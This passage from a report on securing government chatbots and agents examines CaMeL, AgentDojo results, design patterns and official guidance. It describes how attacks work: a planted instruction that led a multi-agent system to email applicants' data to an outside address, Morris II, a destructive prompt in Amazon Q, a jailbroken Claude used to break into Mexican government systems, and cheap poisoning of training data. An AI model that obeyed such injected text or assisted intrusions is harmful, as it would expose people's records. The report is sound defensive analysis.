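To prevent this, CaMeL tags each value with its source and who may read it. The interpreter also tracks which values depend on which others. For example, the list of free slots depends on a deadline from the letter, so the interpreter marks the list as possibly influenced by the letter.

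Before every tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that developers wrote for that tool. The policy examines the call, its inputs and their tags, then allows the call or blocks it with a reason. A department could let the booking tool accept a date from the letter, but block any email whose recipient came from the letter.

### What the guarantee covers

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines CaMeL's guarantee in two parts. First, the agent's tool calls must follow a program that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as the tool descriptions. Second, the policies must apply to every tool call.

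The first part is limited, because untrusted text can still decide which branch of a program runs. If the planner writes "if the letter says the claim has ended, cancel the appointment", a forged letter can trigger the cancellation, but not an action the planner left out.

Neither part ensures that the content is true. The reader can give the wrong deadline or a misleading summary if it has been hijacked or if the letter is forged. If the parent only asks what the letter means, the agent may take no action for the policies to block. CaMeL would not have prevented a chatbot from repeating a poisoned income limit.

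The second part of the guarantee depends on the policies. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, consider CaMeL immune to reworded attacks if its policies are correct. A policy that allowed emails to any address would satisfy the formal definition and still let the parent's details leak. CaMeL can also run with no policies, as Peters-Gill's team chose to do in their experiments, and then only the first part of the guarantee holds. A department that buys a product based on CaMeL should therefore ask to see the policies.

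CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, so it does not protect against a claimant who tries to misuse the service. The department still needs the database limits and ownership checks described earlier. An honest user can also expose the planner to untrusted text by accident. If the parent pastes the letter into the chat window instead of uploading it, the text becomes part of her request and the planner reads it.

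### When one agent instructs another

The guarantee can fail when several agents work together, even if each one runs CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.2. One agent coordinated the work, one searched a database of job applicants, and one sent messages. The user asked the system to summarize the applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack, a workplace messaging service.

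The researchers had planted an instruction in the database. The first two agents correctly treated it as untrusted data, but the coordinating agent then put the summary containing it into a request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. The messaging agent's planner read the instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

The proposed remedy sends the instruction and the untrusted data through separate channels, with the tags still attached. On a standard benchmark adapted for several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and 0.0% with the remedy. The benchmark's attacks therefore rarely exploited the gap, but the demonstration shows that an attacker who knew about it could.

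This problem could easily arise in government, where one department's agent may need to pass a case to another's. If the first agent summarises the parent's letter and sends the summary as a request, the second cannot tell her wishes from the letter's contents.

### What the AgentDojo benchmark contains

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Nasr and colleagues broke several filters. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four simulated environments, for office work, Slack, travel and banking. They wrote 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file, and 27 goals for an attacker, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing every task with every goal in the same environment gives the number of security tests:

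(40 × 6) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) + (16 × 9) = 629

Ordinary code examines what changed in the simulated accounts to determine whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker succeeded. The designers avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the judge.

### Tasks completed and attacks stopped

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the injections in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Later tests by other researchers confirm that it stops nearly all injections, but not that task performance is comparable.

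Ma and colleagues ran CaMeL with five models on the 57 Slack, travel and banking tasks, with 389 attack cases. The adaptive attacker was a language model that rewrote each injection over six rounds and received as feedback only how often it had worked.

| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Attack success without CaMeL | Attack success with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
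| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

CaMeL's results were almost the same whether the attacker rewrote the injections or used fixed ones. Against PIGuard, one of the filters tested earlier, the same attacker raised the success rate on GPT-4o-mini from 0% to 28%. Disguising an attack doesn't help against CaMeL because CaMeL doesn't need to recognise it. However, the attacker had only six rounds, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that one with more resources might do better. All the attacks that succeeded against CaMeL were in the travel tasks, which suggests that protection varies with each service's tools and policies.

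Usefulness fell sharply, by 25 to 51 percentage points. With Claude Haiku 4.5, CaMeL reduced successful attacks from about seven to two, but completed tasks fell from 40 to 23. An operator might reasonably reject that tradeoff for a low-risk service. It is easier to accept where one successful attack could redirect someone's benefit payments, especially because a model that resists today's attacks may not resist new ones.

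*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar result on the full benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, which completed 29 of the 97 tasks without an attack. The paper's own defence, also called SecureClaw, completed 59. Some of Ma's team also developed a competitor, ROPE, which blocks a tool call when a sensitive input came from untrusted text. On GPT-4o-mini, ROPE completed 59.6% of tasks, but 4.4% of attacks succeeded. Developers of rival systems have little incentive to get the best performance out of CaMeL, but two separate groups found large drops in task completion.

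In tests of the multi-agent version, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the drop in completed tasks under CaMeL tended to shrink as models became more capable, and was modest for the strongest ones. A strong planner is more likely to write a working program without seeing the data. But capability can't be the whole explanation, since DeepSeek V4 Flash completed the most tasks without CaMeL and had the largest drop with it.

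### Tasks that can't be planned in advance

CaMeL has more trouble when the right next step depends on what the agent finds. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, note that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way, and they wrote 60 new ones that all do. Some third-party instructions in these new tasks are genuine and necessary, such as a message on a checkout page asking the user to log in first.

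CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. Without a defence, the three commercial models among the four completed between 52% and 60% of the tasks. No attack succeeded against CaMeL, but agents using it were of no practical use in this comparison because they never finished a task.

The score of zero may partly reflect the test setup. Ma and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote AgentDyn, left CaMeL out of their tests on these tasks because it needs extensive policies for each set of tools. Still, the weakness follows from CaMeL's design. If the letter says that the parent must register with a clinic before booking, the program may not include that step, because the planner wrote it without seeing the letter. The agent would then have to stop and ask her for a new instruction.

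### The extra computing cost

CaMeL also needs more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, on the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent. This was the largest increase of any defence in the comparison.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen cost even more to run, because the planner has to allow for every screen that might appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that 17 such tasks cost $5.40, or $11.57 with an added check on web page content. A department that controls its own booking system can avoid much of this cost by giving the agent a booking function instead of a screen.

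### Six design patterns and Meta's Rule of Two

CaMeL is the most elaborate of six patterns in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. All six follow the principle that untrusted text an agent has read must not be able to trigger an action with harmful effects. The paper applies the patterns to ten imagined services but reports no attack tests, so its assessments rest on reasoning about each design.

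With the **action-selector** pattern, the model matches a request to one of a fixed set of actions and never receives the results, so text planted in them can't affect it. However, the agent can take only actions its developers foresaw, and it can't use the results of one action to choose another.

A **plan-then-execute** agent chooses all its actions before it reads any outside data. The data can't add an action, but it can change the details of one, such as the body of an email. The agent also can't adjust its plan if the data shows that the plan was wrong.

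The **map-reduce** pattern suits large numbers of documents. A separate model reads each one and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no, and another component combines the answers. A malicious document can then distort only its own answer. The pattern works only if each document can be read separately, so an agent that had to compare two documents couldn't use it.

The **dual LLM** pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, separates a model that can use tools from one that reads untrusted text. The first model refers to the second one's answers only by variable name, as CaMeL's planner does with `latest`. Some tasks are hard to plan this way because the first model has no access to the text's contents.

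In the **code-then-execute** pattern, the first model writes a full program. CaMeL is the paper's example, with the costs described above.

**Context minimisation** removes the user's words before the model writes its reply. If someone asks a benefits chatbot a question and adds an instruction to promise a higher payment, the software turns the question into a database query, then deletes the message. The model writes the answer from the query's results alone, so it can't take account of anything else the user wrote, such as a request for a simpler explanation. This is the only one of the six designs aimed mainly at attacks in the user's message.

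The paper recommends combining these patterns. The booking agent might use a program to handle the letter and a fixed set of actions it can take on her record.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives designers a simpler test. Unless a person supervises it, an agent should have no more than two of three abilities within one session: processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. The rule is easy to apply but coarse, since an agent with only two of these abilities can still do harm. For example, an agent that reads forged letters and changes bookings could cancel many appointments without access to any private data.

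### Booking an appointment from a letter

The booking agent has all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two because it reads a letter that anyone could have written, has access to the parent's claim, and changes a booking. Under the rule, the parent therefore has to approve the result. The table shows how much the letter should influence each step.

| Step | What the letter may influence | What the letter may not influence | What sets the limit |
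|---|---|---|---|
| Write the program | Nothing | Which tools the agent uses | The planner never sees the letter |
| Read the letter | Appointment type, deadline, reference number | Any tool call | The reader has no tools and answers in set forms |
| Find free slots | Which genuine slots appear | Whose claim the software opens, or which offices exist | The login session and the department's own list of offices |
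| Choose and confirm | The details offered to the parent | Her decision | A confirmation screen outside the model's control |
| Book | The details she has confirmed | Any other change, such as new bank details | The program and the booking policy |
| Send a confirmation | Nothing | The recipient's address | The contact details already on record |

The parent has to confirm once, just before the booking. The screen should show the appointment type, the office, the date and any existing appointment the new one would replace. These details should come straight from the booking system, not from the model.

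Her approval protects her only if she can recognise a mistake. She'll probably notice an appointment in the wrong city, but she may not know whether the department really wanted to see her. The department does know, so software can look up the letter's reference number and check that the department sent her the letter and requested the appointment. This catches most forgeries before she sees the confirmation screen.

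People tire of checking, as Supabase warned, and *Design Patterns* points out that even a careful reader can miss data hidden in an email using invisible characters. Reviewing an action is also much harder by voice than on a desktop screen, which matters for claimants who are blind or use the telephone. A department can keep approvals meaningful by asking for them only when an action has consequences, and by offering staff help to anyone who can't easily check the details.

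Developers also need to know that the planner hasn't left the confirmation out. CaMeL's policies examine one tool call at a time, and they can't easily express a rule about the whole program. Nikolaou and colleagues added a check that runs before the program does. It converts the program into a map of every path the program could take, then tests each path against a rule. For the booking agent, the rule could be:

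A[ ¬book U confirm ]

On every path through the program, the parent must confirm before any booking happens. If a path breaks this rule, the software rejects the program before any tool runs and sends the planner a description of the fault so it can try again. The check simplifies loops, so it may also reject some safe programs.

The wording of the user's request also affects whether an attack succeeds. "Book the appointment this letter asks for" names the action, while "Do whatever this letter asks" lets the letter's text determine it. When Ma and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini with no defence, fixed attacks succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the user had left the action open and 43.3% of cases where the request specified everything. The first figure comes from only 24 cases, but the same pattern appeared with most of the filters.

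Many people who upload a confusing official letter will want to type that second request. The agent could explain the letter and list a few things it can do, such as booking an appointment or sending a document. The parent's choice then becomes the request that the planner receives. A forged letter might still mislead her into choosing the wrong action, but the agent wouldn't act until she chose.

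### How far the UK government has gone

In March 2026, the Government Digital Service reported its experiments with agents and planned to start testing ways to offer GOV.UK Chat across the GOV.UK website later that year. Four months later, *GOV.UK app* (Cummings, 2026) still described the work on agents as exploratory. Cummings, the service's director for GOV.UK products, expects agents to help people complete tasks and find the right support.

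Neither post describes a security design for these agents or says which actions an agent might take, whether it would read uploaded documents, or when the user would have to confirm an action. These omissions are understandable for early experiments, but outsiders can't yet judge whether the agents would use anything like the designs above.

Work on personal records has a firmer timetable. Cummings announced a test, starting in July 2026, that would let people view their driver and vehicle information from the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA) in the app. A wider release was planned for later that year. The post presents this feature separately from the chatbot. An app can use ordinary software to show people their own driving records, without a language model reading them.

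The risk would change if GOV.UK Chat gained access to those records, because its prompt would then contain private data. The risk would change again if the chatbot could also update an address or read a letter. Each addition may look like a small improvement, so the team would need to review the chatbot's data access and abilities together each time.

CaMeL's main results come from simulated services, so they don't show how it would perform with real claimants and letters. The action selector, the simplest of the six patterns, is closer to live use. GOV.UK Chat's router already works much like one, picking from a fixed list of ways to respond, although none of its choices changes a record.

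Some useful agents might need little more than that. Cummings quotes a question from a GOV.UK Chat user about renewing a lost provisional driving licence. An agent could offer to order a replacement, check the signed-in person's record through a fixed function and send the licence to the address on file. It wouldn't have to read letters, web pages or anything else written by an outsider, so the department could build it without CaMeL and avoid the drop in completed tasks that CaMeL causes.

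## Official guidance and the public record of government chatbots

A department that wants to build an agent for replacing lost driving licences can find plenty of official advice on securing it. Most of this advice is voluntary, and very little draws on experience with chatbots that serve the public.

### Advice on prompt injection

In his post for the NCSC, David C prioritises limits on the chatbot's actions over filtering. He likes a rule, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing text from someone should have only that person's privileges. While reading a note from a nursery, the childcare chatbot could then do only what the nursery may do, so it couldn't change the parent's bank details or look up the rest of her claim.

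This rule would stop the booking agent from working if it were applied strictly. Anyone could have written the letter, so an agent that read it would lose access to the parent's appointments. CaMeL can avoid this by giving the letter to a model that has no tools.

David C accepts that operators can make injection harder by marking outside text as data. But he warns against lists of banned phrases, which attackers can reword endlessly, and against any product sold as able to "stop" prompt injection. Marking may deserve more caution than he gives it, because Nasr and colleagues had little trouble getting past Spotlighting, the Microsoft marking method he cites.

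He advises logging enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including all the model's inputs and outputs and every tool call. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, so a run of failed tool calls may reveal it before it succeeds. This is good advice for a booking agent, but a chatbot that only answers questions makes few calls that could fail, and full logs of its conversations would themselves be a store of sensitive data.

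The post doesn't ask for testing or for a person to approve actions. The Center for Internet Security, whose March 2026 report is for US state, local, tribal and territorial governments, recommends both. The press release, the Center for Internet Security's *New CIS Report Warns Prompt Injection Attacks Pose Growing Risk* (2026), lists six measures:

- rules on how and when employees may use generative AI
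- least privilege for access to sensitive systems and data
- human approval before an AI tool runs code or makes a high-impact change, such as erasing data
- an inventory of the data, systems and tools that AI can reach
- staff training on risks such as prompt injection
- AI security checks as part of penetration tests, in which hired testers try to break in

The inventory could be the most useful item for a chatbot that gains features gradually, because it would show when a service that already read outside text also gained access to private records.

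Much of the list concerns tools that staff use, and training employees doesn't help a parent who uploads a forged letter from home. The evidence behind the report also comes mainly from the workplace. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* describes a survey of 51 chief information officers in US states and territories, 82% of whom reported that employees used generative AI in their daily work, up from 53% a year earlier. These figures measure how many offices an attacker could target, but not how many were attacked.

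The report's examples of attacks include demonstrations and real incidents. In one demonstration, instructions hidden in a page of documentation made a coding assistant send an access key to an outside address. In another, known as Morris II, a malicious email entered the knowledge base of an email assistant, which then copied the instructions into new emails. In a real incident in July 2025, an update to Amazon's Q coding tool included a prompt instructing the agent to delete files and cloud data. Amazon issued a patch two days later. None of the examples that Help Net Security describes involves a government chatbot for the public.

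### Advice on poisoned data

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK published joint guidance on protecting the data that AI systems learn from and use. According to CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), federal agencies are "encouraged" to review the guidance, so they are not required to follow it.

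NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) relies on 2023 research into cheap ways to poison large training collections. Some collections are only lists of web addresses. If a site on the list closes, an attacker can buy its expired domain and change what later users of the list download. In many cases, buying enough domains to poison a collection effectively would cost roughly $1,000, and in one case as little as $60. Wikipedia is also vulnerable because it copies its pages at known times. An attacker could add false text just before a copy is made, leaving volunteers too little time to notice. The researchers estimated that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

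The owner of a dataset can defend against changed pages by publishing a hash, a short code computed from the original content, so that users can discard anything that no longer matches. A department that rents a finished model can't run this check itself. The NSA and its partners suggest asking the supplier to certify that the training data contained no known compromised material, which is reasonable but doesn't cover undiscovered poisoning.

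Other parts of the guidance suit a chatbot's knowledge base better. The agencies recommend keeping a permanent record of every change to the data and having the person who makes each change digitally sign it. If the income limit on the childcare page changed overnight, staff could see whose account had changed it. The signature wouldn't show whether the new limit was right, and someone who stole the editor's signing key could forge a valid signature. The agencies also advise giving an AI system's output the same classification as its input. A chatbot's answer about a claim would then need as much protection as the claim itself, including when the answer is stored in logs.

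Later experiments have weakened the case for two of the recommendations. The agencies suggest adding clean training data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, but the larger models that Souly and colleagues trained were no harder to poison, despite training on far more clean text. The agencies also suggest that a sudden, dramatic change in a system's performance is more likely to mean an attack, while a gradual one is probably ordinary drift in the data. But a monitor that tracked overall accuracy would miss an attack as narrowly targeted as PoisonedRAG.

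### Rules for government services in the UK and China

The UK government's *AI Insights* guidance on prompt risks, updated in March 2026, covers injection and the poisoning of a RAG system's sources. It also warns of "denial of wallet" attacks, in which someone uses so much of the paid-for model that the service becomes unavailable. Departments must evaluate all the data that passes through a system and check every response before returning it. The guidance describes a failure to protect users adequately as "a breach of duty", but it doesn't name a law that creates the duty or a body that would enforce it.

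The guidance's most practical advice is to automate security tests and run them continuously, because safeguards rarely transfer fully from one model or supplier to another. This applies to GOV.UK Chat, which changed supplier between its pilots. The guidance also tells departments not to rely on secrecy for security. The Government Digital Service keeps its prompts private, which is consistent with this advice as long as its other safeguards would still work if the prompts leaked.

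China comes closest to having compulsory rules for government chatbots. The *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and the country's main planning agency, cover chatbots that answer the public as well as systems for staff. The agencies call the guidelines a "basic reference", but most of the instructions use the word "shall". The guidelines also require departments to comply with China's Interim Measures on generative AI services, which are binding regulations. The guidelines alone therefore don't make clear whether any one instruction is legally binding.

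The instructions are broader than those in the British and American documents. Departments must verify users' identities, control access, and detect and intercept prompt injection. Before launch, they must test the model, its answers, its configuration and the data connected to it. They must then keep logs, audit them regularly and report security incidents as regulations require. The agencies cite no experiments or past attacks to support these measures.

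Services for the public also need a process for reviewing content. Staff could check the answers, but departments may also use automated checks or compare the output of several models. No office could read thousands of chatbot answers a day before sending them, so automated checks seem likely. Comparing models may catch a fabricated answer from one of them, but it would help much less against a poisoned knowledge base, because models given the same false passage could easily agree.

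Two features of the Chinese approach make it hard to copy. The same filters that intercept attacks must also find "sensitive content", so a high blocking rate would be weak evidence of security. County and lower-level governments should also, in principle, use the models of the government above them instead of building their own. This spares small offices work they may lack the skills to do, but a flaw in the shared system could affect every office that uses it.

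| Guidance | Data access | Filtering | Testing | Logging | Human approval | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC post | Same privileges as the text's author | Reduces risk only; avoid banned-phrase lists | Not requested | Inputs, outputs and tool calls | Not requested | No |
| CIS report | Least privilege, with an inventory | Not among the six measures | Penetration tests | Regular reviews | Before running code or high-impact changes | No |
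| NSA, CISA and partners | Classification, access controls and encryption | Removal of suspicious training data | Security and adversarial tests | Signed record of data changes; monitoring of inputs and outputs | Not a general requirement | No |
| UK *AI Insights* | No specific limits | All data in and out | Continuous and automated | Monitoring, with security audits | Not requested | Guidance only |
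| China's guidelines | Identity checks and access controls | Interception of attacks; content screening | Before launch | Logs with regular audits | One option for reviewing answers | Partly |

The agreement on limiting access is encouraging because this measure also has the strongest experimental support. The documents differ on human approval more than a department might expect. Someone who followed only the NCSC post could build an agent that changed bank details without asking the claimant to confirm.

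### Wrong answers, silly answers and attacks

The best-known failures of official chatbots came from ordinary questions of the kind the services were built to answer, not from attacks. In March 2024, MyCity, New York City's chatbot for business owners, told reporters at The Markup, among other things, that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, which is illegal. Two months earlier, Austria's public employment service launched a careers chatbot, the Berufsinfomat, and critics soon showed that it steered men towards computing and women towards subjects such as gender studies.

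In early 2026, the American nutrition site realfood.gov invited visitors to ask Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, about food. Mullin (2026) reported in *RFK Jr. Says Americans Need More Protein. His Grok-Powered Food Website Disagrees* that some of Grok's advice contradicted the government's new dietary guidelines. Other people deliberately got ridiculous replies from it, according to 404 Media's *RFK Jr's Nutrition Chatbot Recommends Best Foods to Insert Into Your Rectum*. Grok also answered a question about the most nutritious part of the human body to eat.

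People could get these replies without breaking into anything because the site's question box redirected them to Grok, with no sign that the government had added its own safeguards. Government Executive (2026) found it unclear whether anyone had adapted the chatbot for government use, or whether users should treat its answers as official recommendations. After reporters asked about the arrangement, the administration removed Grok's name from the invitation. The absurd answers embarrassed the department but did not give the people who provoked them access to its systems.

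SentinelOne's test of EduBot is still the clearest case of successful manipulation of an official chatbot. Testers also manipulated early versions of GOV.UK Chat. Both cases show that official chatbots can be vulnerable, but the testers were looking for weaknesses to report and did not obtain anyone's records.

SlashGear's *How Hackers Used A Popular AI* reports that attackers spent about a month, beginning in December 2025, using Anthropic's Claude to break into Mexican government systems. They took 150 gigabytes of data, including 195 million tax and voting records. Claude refused at first but cooperated once the attackers gave it a plan of action. The account comes from Gambit Security, the company that investigated. If it is accurate, the attackers jailbroke a commercial chatbot and used it as a hacking tool. That would not be an example of an attack on a government chatbot, since a Mexican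 agency without one would have been just as exposed.

A news search for attacks on government chatbots returned ten results, none of which reported a confirmed theft of citizens' records through such a chatbot. A search this small could easily miss a case that appeared only in a local newspaper, an auditor's report or another language, so it can't establish that no theft has occurred.

### What the silence could mean

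Simple jailbreaks made up about one in 50 questions in GOV.UK Chat's pilots, which suggests that people try them fairly often. Skilled attacks may be rare, but the pilots give no count of them. The Center for Internet Security judges that criminals and other hostile groups are already testing prompt injection to steal information, but it bases this on public reporting and gives no figure for public-service chatbots.

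A better explanation is that most of these chatbots have had access to little data worth stealing. GOV.UK Chat can't look up personal records, EduBot told its testers that it had no student data, and realfood.gov sent its visitors to another company's product. If this is the main reason for the lack of reported thefts, the record so far is no evidence that the next generation of chatbots, which can read records, will be safe.

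Departments may also have failed to notice attacks. Meta took weeks to discover the Instagram breach, even though the victims had lost their accounts and had reason to complain. A claimant whose record was read without their knowledge, or a parent who believed a poisoned answer, would not know to complain.

Finally, a department may discover an attack and keep it private. A simple calculation shows how much undetected and unreported attacks could hide. Suppose, purely for illustration, that departments notice 30% of successful attacks and that 20% of those become public. Each success then has a 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% chance of becoming known. If there had been 20 successes, the chance that none of them became public would be

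(1 − 0.06)^20 ≈ 29%

With 100 successes, it would fall to about 0.2%. The lack of public reports is therefore fairly good evidence against many successful attacks, but very weak evidence against a few. The real rates could be much lower than these, particularly for attacks that only change an answer.

### What governments disclose

In October 2024, Lord Clement-Jones asked the UK government how it had assessed the risk of prompt injection when generative AI processes material from outside government, and whether it had detected any such attacks. The minister, Lord Vallance, replied that the government had assessed the risks in its framework for generative AI and kept them under review, but he didn't say whether it had detected an attack. Parallel Parliament's *Cybersecurity* (2024) republished the reply, and Willison reproduced the exchange on his blog with the same wording.

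This reply does not show that attacks had occurred. The government may have had none to report, or no central record of them. It may also have worried that an admission would tell attackers which methods it could detect. But if the department had checked and detected none, it could easily have said so, and the omission leaves a gap in the public record. In an earlier question, also republished by Parallel Parliament, a member of the House of Lords asked what the government was doing to reduce the risk in its own workplaces. The minister answered in general terms about international work and a forthcoming AI summit.

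The government has since said more about GOV.UK Chat in its parliamentary answer of March 2026 and the transparency record, but the full results of the outside tests remain unpublished. A department has good reason to withhold the details of a working attack, but it could still publish how many attacks the testers tried, how many succeeded and which version they tested.

| Form of disclosure | What it revealed | What it left out |
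|---|---|---|
| UK parliamentary answer, 2024 | The government had assessed the risk | Whether it had detected any attacks |
| UK parliamentary answer, 2026 | Guardrails stopped every known attempt in one pilot | How staff looked for attempts that succeeded |
| GOV.UK Chat's transparency record | The design and the testers' general conclusions | The number and type of attacks |
| SentinelOne's account of EduBot | How a successful attack worked | Which government, and how many attempts |
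| Meta's notices to US states | Dates, causes and numbers of people | Which personal information the intruders saw |

The most useful numbers in this table come from notices that Meta, a private company, had to file under state data breach laws. The British disclosures on attacks, by contrast, depended largely on what ministers and officials chose to include. UK public bodies do have a comparable legal duty to tell the data protection regulator about personal data breaches that put people at risk, so a department that found a large theft of claimants' records would struggle to keep it entirely secret. The duty wouldn't normally apply to a false income limit planted in a chatbot's guidance, because no personal data would have been lost, altered or disclosed.
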